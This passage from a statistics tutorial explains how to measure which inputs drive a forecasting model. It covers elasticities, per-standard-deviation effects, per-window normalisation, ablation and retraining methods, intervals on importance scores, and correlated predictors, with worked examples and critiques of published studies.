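The Kelvin scale has a true zero, but a 10 per cent rise in kelvins turns a mild day of 15 °C into one of almost 44 °C. The problem is similar but milder for life expectancy. It also has a true zero, but no country is anywhere near it, and 10 per cent of 72 years is a very large change.

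Rates and shares need care even though they have a true zero. Suppose a forecast of 100 rises by 2 for each percentage point of unemployment, which stands at 5 per cent. The elasticity is 2 × 5 / 100 = 0.1. If the analyst instead enters the employed share of the workforce, 95 per cent, the same model has an elasticity of −1.9, which is 19 times as large in magnitude, although the two inputs contain the same information. Growth rates are worse because they can cross zero, where the elasticity is also zero. Using a shock of one percentage point avoids both problems.

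Analysts often take the logarithm of a skewed predictor, such as GDP per head, before training. A 10 per cent shock to the predictor then adds ln(1.1), or about 0.095, to its natural logarithm. If the pipeline also standardises the logarithms, the shock adds 0.095/s to z at every date, where s is the SD of the logarithms. Multiplying the logarithm by 1.1 instead raises the original value to the power 1.1, so the size of the shock depends on the predictor's units. A value of 15,000 in dollars becomes about 39,200, a rise of 162 per cent, while the same value recorded as 15 in thousands of dollars becomes 19.7, a rise of 31 per cent.

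Many pipelines use ln(1 + x) for counts that can be zero. The analyst then has to convert back to the count, raise it by 10 per cent and apply ln(1 + x) again. A count of zero stays at zero, so a percentage shock can't show how the forecast for a peaceful country would respond to an outbreak of violence.

### How spread enters the result

Elasticities also depend on how far a predictor's mean lies from zero compared with its spread. Where the response is close to a straight line, the per-standard-deviation effect is the slope times the SD. Substituting this into the point elasticity, at the mean of the predictor, gives

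elasticity = (per-standard-deviation effect / forecast) × (mean / SD)

In the demand example, a rise of one SD in today's temperature adds 1 GW, or 2 per cent, to the forecast. In Celsius, the mean temperature is 3 SDs above zero, so the elasticity is 2 per cent times 3, which is the 0.06 found before. In Fahrenheit, the mean is 59 and the SD is 9, so the mean is 6.6 SDs above zero and the elasticity is 0.13. The effect per SD is 1 GW on both scales, because moving the zero changes neither the spread of temperatures nor the forecast.

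The multiplier can decide a ranking by itself. Take two predictors with illustrative values, and suppose that one SD of either raises the forecast by 5 per cent:

| Predictor | Mean | SD | Mean / SD | Per-SD effect | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 72 | 8 | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| GDP per head (dollars) | 15,000 | 20,000 | 0.75 | 5% | 0.0375 |

The elasticity for life expectancy is 12 times the elasticity for GDP per head, although the forecaster responds equally to a one-SD change in either predictor. The difference arises because one per cent of life expectancy is about nine months, or 0.09 SD, while one per cent of GDP per head is 150 dollars, or 0.0075 SD.

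Both columns are correct. The elasticity is the one to use when planning for a 1 per cent change, and the per-standard-deviation effect is the one to use when asking which predictor makes forecasts vary more. An analyst can convert slopes to either. Pizarroso and colleagues note that their slope measures scale in proportion to the units, so an analyst who did not normalise the inputs before training can rescale the slopes afterwards. The slope for a standardised input is already a per-standard-deviation effect for small changes.

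The SD also has weaknesses. An SD of 8 years in life expectancy describes differences between countries, while life expectancy within one country might move by only a year or two in a decade. For a forecast about one country, the SD of its own past values is a better unit. When a predictor is skewed, subtracting one SD can also produce an impossible value. Lowering the average GDP per head by one SD, for example, would give −5,000 dollars. Moving the predictor between two values that occur in the data, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles, avoids this problem.

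### A published ranking: the drivers of migration

The effect of spread matters for a prominent application of elasticities. Gaskin and Abel (2025), in *Deep learning four decades of human migration*, trained a neural network to estimate annual migration between 230 countries and regions since 1990. The network estimates past flows and does not forecast, but the test works in the same way. Its inputs are 18 covariates, including population, GDP, trade, distance, religion, language and deaths in conflict, together with a memory of earlier years. For each continuous covariate, the researchers computed

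ν = | (χ / T) × ∂T/∂χ |

where χ is the covariate and T is the number of people born in one country who move from a second country to a third. This is the point elasticity without its sign.

On average, the network was most sensitive to life expectancy and mortality rates, which Gaskin and Abel suggest stand in for a country's quality of life. Among the economic covariates, it was most sensitive to GDP per head. It was more sensitive to religious similarity than to linguistic similarity, and least sensitive to data on conflict and refugee stocks.

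The arithmetic of elasticities alone would produce nearly the same order. If the network responded equally to one SD of every covariate, life expectancy would still have a far higher elasticity than GDP per head, because its values lie many SDs above zero.

Conflict deaths are at the other extreme, since most countries have none in most years. The elasticity is the slope multiplied by the covariate's value, so it is zero wherever there are no deaths, however steep the slope. If one country in ten has any conflict deaths, the average elasticity over all countries is a tenth of the average over those that do. Refugee stocks are similar, since most pairs of countries have few refugees between them.

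The average can therefore be low even if the response is strong in a few places. The same network estimates that about 77,000 Nigerian-born people moved to Chad, Niger and Cameroon in 2014, when Boko Haram's attacks escalated. The ranking doesn't show that conflict has little effect on the network's estimates, let alone on migrants' decisions. It would be fairer to compare effects per standard deviation and to average countries in conflict separately.

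Life expectancy raises another difficulty because it enters the network three times, for the countries of birth, origin and destination. When people leave their country of birth, the first two inputs are equal. A partial derivative changes one and holds the other fixed, so it assigns two life expectancies to the same country.

The network reads covariates that have been put through a Yeo-Johnson transform, here called ψ, and then standardised. The transform pulls in long tails and, depending on a parameter, can act like a logarithm or leave the data unchanged. Putting these values into the elasticity formula instead of the raw ones would have given a covariate an elasticity of zero at its transformed mean.

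Gaskin and Abel avoided this. Their methods section defines x as the untransformed covariate and converts the slope with the chain rule:

ν = | ∂u/∂χ × ∂ψ/∂x | × |x|

Here χ is the transformed covariate and u is the network's output, the logarithm of the flow. The slope of a logarithm is already a relative change, so the formula does not need to divide by T.

However, the printed formula has no factor for the second step, standardisation, which divides the transformed covariate by its SD. The full chain rule must divide the slope by that SD too. The formula is complete if ψ stands for both steps together. If ψ covers only the transform and the code follows the formula as printed, each elasticity is off by a factor equal to the SD. The elasticity would be eight times too high for a covariate that the transform leaves unchanged and that has an SD of 8, but one and a half times too high for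 a logged covariate with an SD of 1.5. Such errors could change the ranking. Readers can check by recomputing the elasticities, because the code and trained networks are public and Gaskin's data repository holds the covariates in both scaled and unscaled form.

### Forecasters that normalise each window

Some forecasters standardise every window by its own mean and SD, and for them a shock to the whole window gives an answer that is fixed in advance. The best-known method is reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed it for series whose mean and variance drift over time. Their published code, *RevIN (ICLR 2022)*, computes a separate mean and SD for each input series in each window. With μ and σ for these two figures, the network reads (x − μ) /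 σ, and the μ and σ of the target's window turn its output back into a forecast:

forecast = σ × network output + μ

*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) includes two more trained constants in the formulas, but these are the same for every window and do not affect the argument.

Multiplying all of a covariate's values by 1.1 also multiplies the window's μ and σ by 1.1, so the network input doesn't change and the elasticity is exactly 0.

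Multiplying the target's own window by 1.1 also leaves the network's input and output unchanged, but the last step uses the larger μ and σ, so the forecast rises by exactly 10 per cent and the elasticity is 1. For example, if the window has a mean of 50 GW and an SD of 2 GW and the network returns 0.5, the forecast is 51 GW. After the shock, the mean is 55 GW, the SD is 2.2 GW and the forecast is 56.1 GW.

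Neither figure depends on what the network learned, so a network with random weights would give the same two figures. A table of whole-window elasticities for such a model would make the target's past look all-important and every covariate look useless.

Measuring the shock in standard deviations does not help. Adding a constant to a covariate's whole window raises μ by the same amount, so subtracting μ removes the shock. The same shock to the target's window moves the forecast by that constant.

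Mean scaling, another common method, divides each window by its mean absolute value without subtracting anything. Percentage shocks still give the same 0 and 1, but adding a constant to the window does change the network's input. Standardising the whole dataset before applying RevIN makes no difference, because a 10 per cent rise in the raw series still only rescales and shifts the standardised series, and RevIN removes both changes.

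In most implementations the cancellation is only approximate, because they add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, as *FreDN* (2025) does. The cancellation fails for series that hardly vary. For example, if ε is 0.00001 and the window's SD is 0.001, ε is ten times the variance.

Newer variants need checking one by one. *NoRIN* (2026) replaces the straight-line formula with a curved one. According to Berthelier and colleagues, Dish-TS learns its scaling factors from the input, and Non-Stationary Transformers feed the window's mean and standard deviation back into the network. In those designs, the level of a series can still influence the forecast.

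Where the cancellation is exact, the zero correctly describes the forecaster, because the model ignores the level of the covariate. If a price stays constant throughout the window, the forecast is the same whether that price is high or low. But we cannot infer from the zero whether the level would have been useful. Berthelier and colleagues point out that RevIN discards scale and offset that may help prediction.

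They trained the same network, PatchTST, with different normalisations and tested it on users and dates absent from training. When the network forecast 24 steps from the previous 168, RevIN reduced the mean squared error on electricity data from 23.55 under ordinary standardisation to 0.93. On road traffic data it raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30, and it was also worse in the three other traffic settings.

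To detect per-window normalisation without reading the code, an analyst can multiply every value in the target's window by 1.1. If the forecast rises by exactly 10 per cent at every anchor, the model almost certainly rescales its windows.

For such a model, the useful shocks change the shape of the window, for instance by raising only the last day's value. This still changes the other standardised values. If a covariate window is 10, 12, 14 and 16, raising the last value by 10 per cent to 17.6 changes both the mean and the SD, so the standardised third value falls from 0.39 to 0.19 even though its raw value is still 14. The result therefore describes the effect of changing the latest value relative to the rest of the window. Shocking only the future steps also avoids the cancellation, if the forecaster accepts planned future values and scales them by the mean and SD of the past window.

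### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Shock to apply | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| What if this predictor were 10 per cent higher? (only with a meaningful zero) | Multiply the raw value by 1.1, then standardise with the original mean and SD | Elasticity |
| The same question for a logged predictor | Add ln(1.1) to the natural logarithm; for ln(1 + x), convert back to the count first | Elasticity |
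| What if it were 2 °C warmer, or growth one point higher? | Add a fixed amount to the raw value | Change in the forecast, with the amount stated |
| Which predictor's usual variation moves the forecast most? | Add one SD, and state the sample it comes from | Per-standard-deviation effect |
| What would an outbreak or another rare event do? | Replace a typical value with one from a real event | Change in the forecast, for the affected cases |
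| What would larger swings do? | Multiply the distance from the mean by 1.1 | Change in the forecast, labelled as a response to variability |
| How does a model that normalises each window use a covariate? | Raise only the last steps, or only the future ones | Change in the forecast, with the shocked steps stated |

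## Running an ablation

The difficult choice in an ablation is how to define a forecaster without the predictor. In the demand example, defensible definitions give scores that differ by a factor of twenty. An ablation involves no shock, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a shock's size or units.

### The procedure

Before looking at any scores, the analyst fixes the held-out anchors, the horizon and the loss, which is the measure of error. The test then takes four steps:

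1. Run the forecaster at every anchor and record the loss.
2. Remove the predictor's information from every window.
3. Run the forecaster again, or train a new one without the predictor, and record the loss at the same anchors.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one at each anchor, average the differences, and report the average with an interval for its uncertainty.

A positive score means that the forecasts got worse without the predictor.

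To test the effect of a whole measured series, such as temperature, an ablation has to remove the series and every input computed from it, including lagged copies and rolling averages. The calculations below remove only today's temperature and keep yesterday's, to show what each method does when another input contains much the same information.

The loss affects the score. Squared error gives most weight to the days with the largest errors, so a predictor that matters only in heatwaves scores higher under squared error than under absolute error. Percentages also depend on the loss, because when the mean squared error doubles, its square root rises by only 41 per cent.

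*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, describes 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to score, and how to summarise the results. The choices are independent, so a paper has to state all three. For example, shuffling a predictor in a trained model and retraining the model without it differ only in how they remove the predictor. Both methods remove one predictor at a time and score the error over a dataset.

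### Scoring the error or the movement of the forecast

Some tools remove an input without comparing the forecast with the outcome. Nixtla's *Test forecast sensitivity*, a guide to the company's pre-trained forecaster TimeGPT, describes one such tool. It replaces an input with its historical average (or, for a categorical input, the most common value), runs the forecast again and reports how much the forecast changed.

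The guide's example is a year of invented shop data in which a promotion adds 16 units to daily demand. For a later promotion week, the tool gave the promotion a score of +1.00 unit. The score would have been about 14 or more for a forecaster that had learned the promotion's effect. The low score shows that TimeGPT hardly responded to the promotion, but it does not show that promotions hardly affect demand or that the promotion data are useless for forecasting.

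A short formula connects the two kinds of score. Let e be the original error (outcome minus forecast) and c the amount by which the removal lowers the forecast. The new error is e + c, so the squared error changes by

(e + c)² − e² = c² + 2ec

The term c² is the squared movement of the forecast, which can be computed without knowing the outcome. If the original errors are unrelated to the movement, as they are for a forecaster that has learned the true rule, the term 2ec averages zero and the two scores agree.

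The change in the forecast and the change in its error disagree when a forecaster has fitted noise, as the earlier one did by adding 0.5 × z3 for a useless third predictor. Holding z3 at zero changes the forecast by a mean square of 0.25, but 2ec averages −0.5, so the mean squared error falls by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

### What to put in the predictor's place

Most trained networks need a value for every input, so a fixed-model ablation has to replace the removed input with another value. There is no standard way to choose this value for time series. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) describes the usual treatment of absent inputs as largely heuristic.

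Covert and colleagues require that the output no longer depend on the removed values. Blurring an image fails this test because large shapes remain visible. Smoothing a time series also fails, because the level and trend remain.

**Zero** is rarely a neutral replacement for a raw input. Setting today's temperature to 0 °C, three standard deviations below the mean, raises the forecaster's mean squared error from 1 to 11. Setting it to 0 °F raises the error to 45. For a standardised input, zero is the mean, so the test measures only the effect of departures from the mean, as *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) points out.

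If we replace z1 with its mean of zero, the demand forecaster returns 50 + z2. Its error is then z1 plus the noise. Each has a variance of 1, so the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.

Replacing an input with its mean works poorly when the forecast responds to that input nonlinearly. The air-conditioning forecaster, f = 100 + 5 × max(0, T − 20), predicts 100, 100 and 125 on days of 5, 15 and 25 °C, an average of 108.3. At the mean temperature of 15 °C, it predicts 100. Mean replacement therefore lowers the average forecast by 8.3, and the ablation score includes the error from this bias as well as the error from not knowing the temperature.

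A window filled with its mean is also flat, unlike any real week of weather. If a forecaster normalises each window, subtracting the window's mean turns any constant into a row of zeros, so filling the window with zero, the long-run mean or 1,000 gives the same forecast.

Some networks first multiply each predictor by a trained number, called a gate. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* ablates a predictor by setting its gate to zero in the trained model. Because the inputs are standardised, this has the same effect as replacing the predictor with its mean over the history up to the anchor, and does not remove it from the design. The other weights don't change, so this is still a fixed-model ablation.

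One way to ablate a predictor is to shuffle its values, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests. The general method, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe it in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, is to randomly reorder one predictor's values across the dataset, leave everything else in place, and record the increase in loss.

In the demand example, the forecaster now receives the temperature of some other day. The difference between the temperatures of two unrelated days has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the mean squared error rises from 1 to 3. Hooker and Mentch prove that for any linear model fitted by least squares, the expected increase in squared error per observation is twice the squared coefficient times the predictor's variance. Mean replacement gives half that increase, because it removes the real signal without adding a false one.

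The order of averaging also matters. If the analyst runs many shuffles, averages the forecasts for each day and then computes the error, the false signals cancel and the error is 2 again. Computing the error for each shuffle and then averaging the errors gives 3.

For a forecasting model, the analyst should move whole windows from one anchor to another and keep the hours within each window in order. Each series then keeps its internal pattern and loses only its link to the target. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) does this in a study of bursts of high-energy particles from the Sun. A test in *t0* instead shuffles the individual hours of a covariate, which also destroys its daily cycle. Worse forecasts could then come from either the lost link or a series unlike any in the training data.

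**Draws conditional on the other predictors.** Even whole-window shuffling can pair a July temperature with January daylight, and the forecaster then has to extrapolate. The remedy is to draw a value that is plausible given the other inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, do it in five steps:

1. Convert every predictor to a bell-shaped scale by matching its ranks to those of a normal distribution.
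2. Predict the chosen predictor from all the others with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals, meaning the parts that the regression could not predict.
4. Add the shuffled residuals back to the predictions.
5. Convert the results to the original scale.

Converting to ranks keeps every new value within the observed range. Without this step, some draws in their example fell outside that range. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution if normal correlations on the converted scale fully describe how the predictors depend on one another.

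In the demand example, yesterday's temperature predicts today's with a residual variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The squared difference between a conditional draw and the real value averages twice that variance, so the mean squared error rises only to 1.20.

| What stands in for today's temperature | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The real value | 1 | |
| 0 °F | 45 | 44 |
| 0 °C | 11 | 10 |
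| The mean, 15 °C | 2 | 1 |
| A shuffled value | 3 | 2 |
| A draw given yesterday's temperature | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The forecaster and the predictor are the same in every row. Scores from papers that use different replacements therefore can't be compared.

The choice of replacement values can also reverse a comparison between explanation methods. *TempShap* (2026) ranked the inputs of forecasting models by several methods, then deleted inputs in the order of each ranking. When the deleted values were replaced with means, one method beat PAX-TS in 24 of 27 runs. When they were replaced with conditional means from a Gaussian model, it won only 3 with the same rankings. But on one of the three datasets, the Gaussian model reconstructed the deleted values less accurately than plain means did in 22 of 72 checks. Anyone who uses conditional replacements should run such a check first.

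### Retraining without the predictor

To find out how much a predictor adds to the other data, the analyst needs a new forecaster that never had it.

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call this method leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. They fit one model with all the predictors and one without predictor j, both on the same part of the data. On the rest, they compute for each observation

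difference = |y − forecast without j| − |y − forecast with j|

In the demand example, a forecaster trained without today's temperature learns to rely more on yesterday's and returns 50 + 1.95 × z2. Its mean squared error is 1.10, so the score is 0.10, compared with 1 for mean replacement and 2 for shuffling. The fixed forecaster relies heavily on today's temperature, even though yesterday's is a good substitute in these data.

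Permute-and-relearn shuffles the predictor in the training data and trains a new model on the result. The column stays but contains only noise, so the new model has the same number of inputs as the original. Hooker and Mentch prefer this to dropping the column because it makes the statistical comparison fairer. With enough data, the demand forecaster learns to ignore the noise and the error is again 1.10. With little data, the network may fit the noise, which raises the score.

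Remove-and-retrain applies the same idea to many inputs at once. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test explanation methods for image classifiers. They replaced a share of the pixels with the mean in both the training and the test images, then trained five new networks for each setting. Accuracy on intact images was 76.68 per cent. When they removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but the retrained networks still reached 63.53 per cent.

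Most of the original network's collapse therefore came from images unlike those it had trained on, and only a small part from lost information. Removing one predictor from a forecaster is a milder change, but if the model isn't retrained, its score still reflects both causes. Replacing a whole predictor with a constant throughout the data and retraining amounts to deleting it.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The country-level DynAttn has 123 predictors, so a full set of ablations with five seeds for each version takes 620 training runs, including five for the complete model. To save effort, analysts usually keep the settings, such as layer sizes and learning rate, that they tuned with all predictors present. This favours the complete model and can inflate every predictor's score.

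| Method | Extra cost per predictor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, zero or closed gate | One more pass over the anchors | How much does this forecaster rely on departures from that value? |
| Shuffled windows | Several passes | How much worse is this forecaster when the predictor's history is realistic but wrong? |
| Conditional draws | A model of the predictor, then several passes | How much does this forecaster rely on what the other predictors do not contain? |
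| Leave-one-covariate-out | One training run per seed | How much does the predictor add to the other data, for this type of model? |
| Permute-and-relearn | One training run per seed and shuffle | The same, with the number of inputs held constant |

Some forecasters, such as the one in *t0*, accept inputs with or without covariates, so an ablation needs neither a replacement value nor retraining. The score still describes only one model, and it depends on how well that model learned to forecast without covariates.

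### A network retrained without each input

The Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service publishes a global record of carbon monoxide that combines a simulation with satellite measurements. The only satellite instrument supplying carbon monoxide data for the record stopped working in early 2025. Harder and Flemming (2026), in *Reconstructing Carbon Monoxide Reanalysis with Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network to estimate the combined record from the simulation alone. The network treats each month and grid point separately, so it is not a windowed forecaster, but the ablation works the same way.

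They trained the network on 2014–2018, retrained it without each input in turn, and scored every version on 2019–2020:

| Input removed | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.074 |
| Simulated carbon monoxide | 0.158 |
| Coordinates | 0.101 |
| Month | 0.098 |
| Simulated formaldehyde | 0.075 |
| Fire emissions: mean | 0.075 |
| Fire emissions: standard deviation | 0.075 |
| Fire emissions: maximum | 0.075 |
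| Simulated isoprene | 0.074 |

The error more than doubles without the simulated carbon monoxide and rises by about a third without the coordinates or the month. These effects are large enough to take seriously, even though they come from single training runs. Harder and Flemming also used the results to drop isoprene from the final network. Retraining without an input is a suitable test for that decision, because the final network would also be trained without isoprene.

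The lower half of the table supports much weaker conclusions. A difference of 0.001 could come from the random start of training, and the study reports no repeated runs or intervals. Harder and Flemming conclude that fire emissions make a small contribution, but they never removed the three fire inputs together, and when one is removed, the other two may make up for it. They also chose the type of model, its settings and its training period by their scores on 2019–2020, so the complete network's error on those years somewhat understates its error on new data. This matters most for differences this small.

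### Removing predictors one after another

In a sequential ablation, the analyst removes a predictor, retrains, removes another without restoring the first, and continues. Each predictor's score is the accuracy lost since the previous step.

These scores depend on the order in which the inputs are removed. In the demand example, the mean squared error is 1 with both temperatures, 1.10 with either one and 4.90 with neither. If today's temperature is removed first, it scores 0.10 and yesterday's scores 3.80. In the opposite order, the scores swap. The rule uses both temperatures in the same way, but whichever is removed last gets nearly all the credit, because the other is no longer there to make up for its loss.

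Averaging over every possible order gives each temperature 1.95. This average is the Shapley value, the most common summary among the methods that Covert and colleagues list. Computing it requires a model for every subset of predictors, or 1,024 models for ten predictors.

Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, made their removals in a single fixed order. They forecast the hourly US/Canadian dollar exchange rate 1, 3, 8 and 24 hours ahead, using market data and 927 news articles about the two countries' central banks. Their models were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. After each removal they retrained the models and recorded the change in R², the share of variance that the forecasts explain.

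A flag for hours with monetary-policy news had the largest positive score. Removing it lowered R² by 0.012, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.006 to 0.018. When Kodeih and colleagues instead removed the news-timing features as a group from the full set, R² fell by only 0.0005. The group test starts from a different set of predictors, and features that raise R² can be offset by others that lower it. They acknowledge that the scores may change with the order of removal.

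Eleven features had statistically supported effects, six of them negative. For example, removing the count of all news articles in the past 24 hours raised R² by 0.010. Kodeih and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that a feature is redundant or harmful, but redundancy alone would give a score near zero because duplicate information doesn't hurt a well-trained model. A score clearly below zero means the feature made the model's forecasts worse, possibly because the model fitted a chance pattern or a relationship that later changed.

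A fixed-model ablation can also produce a negative score when the model's forecasts run too high overall, because a replacement that happens to lower them can reduce the error whether or not the predictor is useful. In either case, the analyst should confirm on fresh data that dropping the predictor helps, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance.

The exchange-rate scores also need a benchmark. A forecast that the rate would not change had an R² of 0.9988 one hour ahead, compared with 0.9150 for the best trained model. The gap is seven times the largest ablation score. Removing a feature could reduce or worsen the faults of a model that far behind, so the scores measure what helps these models but don't establish that the news features would improve on the no-change forecast.

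### Putting an interval on the score

The score is the average difference between two losses on the same dates. Its uncertainty should be estimated from those paired differences, because an unexpected event that increases one loss usually increases the other too, and much of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Suppose an analyst in the demand example retrains the model without today's temperature and scores it on 365 days. The expected score is 0.10. If the days were independent, the daily differences in error would have a standard deviation of about 0.64, giving a 95 per cent interval of 0.03 to 0.16. If the analyst ignored the pairing and treated the two average errors as separate samples, the interval would be −0.12 to 0.31, and the effect would appear uncertain.

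Lei and colleagues build their interval from paired differences:

average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n their number. They also suggest testing the median with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which a few extreme errors cannot dominate. All of these assume independent observations.

Forecast errors are rarely independent. If the model forecasts badly during a heatwave, the errors last for days, and consecutive day-ahead forecasts issued every hour cover mostly the same hours. If each difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades at the same rate over longer gaps, the variance of the average triples. The interval in the example widens to between −0.02 and 0.21, which includes zero.

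The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasts, allows for this:

DM = average difference / √[(γ0 + 2γ1 + … + 2γK) / n]

Here γ0 is the variance of the differences, and γk is their covariance with the differences k steps earlier. K should cover at least the overlap between forecasts. For large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The related Clark–West test compares a model with a smaller version of itself, as in a retrained ablation. It corrects for the error added when the larger model estimates coefficients whose true value is zero. Kodeih and colleagues list both tests as future work.

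A block bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the variance. The analyst cuts the series of differences into blocks of consecutive dates, such as two weeks, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill the original length, and averages the differences in them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval. The blocks must be longer than the stretches over which differences stay correlated. A year has only 26 two-week blocks, so an interval from one year of data is rough.

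The interval covers only variation in whatever the analyst resamples. Resampling dates shows whether the same trained models would score similarly in other periods, but it leaves out the randomness of training, and measuring that requires repeated runs with different seeds. *t0* resamples whole tasks. It reports a gain of 6.3 points from covariates known in advance, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.2 to 10.9. This interval describes how the average gain might vary over another set of similar tasks.

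Kodeih and colleagues pooled results from different models and horizons before testing each feature. With three models and four horizons, the same week of exchange rates can be counted up to twelve times. If the resampling treats those results as independent, the intervals are too narrow.

When many predictors are tested, some pass by chance. Among 123 useless predictors, about six would pass a 5 per cent test. To correct for this, Lei and colleagues divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of predictors tested. Kodeih and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false.

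### Why percentage changes in error should not be averaged

*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* scores an ablation by computing the relative change in squared error at each anchor and averaging those changes:

score = average of (new error − original error) / original error

This ratio becomes enormous when the original error is near zero. If the squared error at one anchor rises from 0.01 to 1, the change is 9,900 per cent, although both forecasts were good.

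Suppose this happens at one anchor, while at 99 others removing the predictor halves the squared error from 100 to 50. The average relative change is (9,900 − 99 × 50) / 100, or +49.5 per cent, so the predictor looks important. But the mean squared error falls by half, from about 99 to 49.5, so the forecaster is much better without the predictor.

A longer test period doesn't fix this score, because it also brings more extreme ratios. In the demand example with bell-shaped noise, the score's expected value is infinite, since some original errors are always so close to zero that the ratios dividing by them dominate the average. The analyst should average the squared errors first and then take one ratio, (new mean squared error / original mean squared error) − 1, which is +100 per cent for mean replacement in this example. A block bootstrap can give an interval for this new score, provided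 that each resample recomputes both means from the same dates.

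## Handling correlated predictors

In the demand example, today's and yesterday's temperatures have a correlation of 0.95. Removing today's temperature adds 1 to the mean squared error with mean replacement and 2 with shuffling, but only 0.0975 with retraining. Removing yesterday's temperature instead gives the same three increases. Removing both and retraining adds 3.9.

The small retrained score follows from a formula for linear rules:

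increase in squared error = β² × (variance of the predictor) × (1 − R²)

Here β is the predictor's coefficient and R² is the share of its variance that the other predictors explain. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) gives the version for two predictors, where R² is their squared correlation. For today's temperature, the score is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. With a correlation of 0.99, the score would fall to 0.02, although the rule would still use today's temperature in the same way.

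### Low scores for an important pair

An analyst who retrains without each temperature in turn could conclude that both are nearly worthless and drop them, which would raise the error from 1 to 4.9. Single ablations don't reveal this, and Hooker and Mentch point out that the joint importance of two predictors can't be recovered from any of the one-at-a-time scores they discuss. Real data can behave the same way. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a study of gene activity in prostate cancer, in which Bradley Efron showed that importance scores can be low when different combinations of predictors give the same prediction.

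Removing two predictors together can also add less error than removing either one alone. If the two temperatures had a correlation of −0.95, they would nearly cancel in the sum z1 + z2, and replacing both with their means would add only 0.1 to the error. Replacing just one would still add 1, because nothing would then cancel the other.

In forecasting, most of this redundancy comes from lags of one series. A load forecaster with a one-week window takes 168 hourly temperatures as input, and each is close to its neighbours, so removing any single hour changes almost nothing. The target's past values also overlap with the covariates. Yesterday's demand already reflects yesterday's heat, so removing the whole temperature series can still give a low score if the forecaster also uses past demand.

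The number of copies also affects the scores. Suppose a forecasting model gives one standardised temperature series a weight of 2, so that shuffling the series scores 8. If the analyst enters the series twice and each copy gets a weight of 1, each copy scores 2. With four copies at a weight of 0.5, each scores 0.5. An unrelated predictor with a weight of 1 scores 2 in all three cases, so it ranks below the single temperature series but above each of the four copies, even though the forecasts are identical. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) describes the same dependence on group size, and adds that a strong predictor in a correlated group does not necessarily score higher than a weaker one.

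### How training divides a shared effect

Elasticities have a related problem, because the training data say little about how to divide an effect between two correlated predictors. The table compares four forecasters for the demand example:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Today's temperature up 1 SD, yesterday's fixed | Today's up 1 SD, yesterday's up 0.95 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + z1 + z2 | 1.0 | +1 GW | +1.95 GW |
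| 50 + 2 × z1 | 1.1 | +2 GW | +2.00 GW |
| 50 + 2 × z2 | 1.1 | 0 | +1.90 GW |
| 50 + 3 × z1 − z2 | 1.4 | +3 GW | +2.05 GW |

The first three forecasters are almost equally accurate, yet their effects for today's temperature are 1, 2 and 0 GW respectively. With fewer than about 160 independent held-out days, the 0.1 difference in error would usually not be statistically significant. In the fourth forecaster, the effect of yesterday's temperature is negative, even though warmth on either day raises demand. Its error is still far below the 4.9 of a forecaster that ignores the weather.

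In an ordinary regression, 100 days of training data are enough to estimate the joint response well, but not the individual responses. The weight on today's temperature has a standard error of about 0.32, so estimates between 0.4 and 1.6 would be unsurprising, and the corresponding elasticity at 15 °C could be from 0.02 to 0.10. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of only 0.10, which puts the joint elasticity between 0.11 and 0.13.

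Many programs for training neural networks penalise large weights by adding the sum of their squares to the error. That sum is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), so the penalty favours an even split. If the true rule used only today's temperature, the penalty could still move much of the weight to yesterday's while raising the squared error by no more than 0.1. An even split in the elasticities is therefore weak evidence that both days matter.

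Decision trees have the opposite tendency, since a tree can make all its early splits on one of two equivalent predictors. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) analyses a linear rule with two correlated inputs and finds that theory determines their total importance but not how a tree divides it between them. Two equally valid trees can give the same input drastically different scores. The paper recommends averaging over many shallow trees, which divides the importance more evenly.

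### Forecasts for inputs that never occur

Shuffling one of two correlated predictors also gives the forecaster combinations that were absent from its training data. In the demand data, the gap between the two temperatures has a standard deviation of 1.6 °C and exceeds 4.7 °C about once a year. After shuffling, it exceeds 4.7 °C on half of days.

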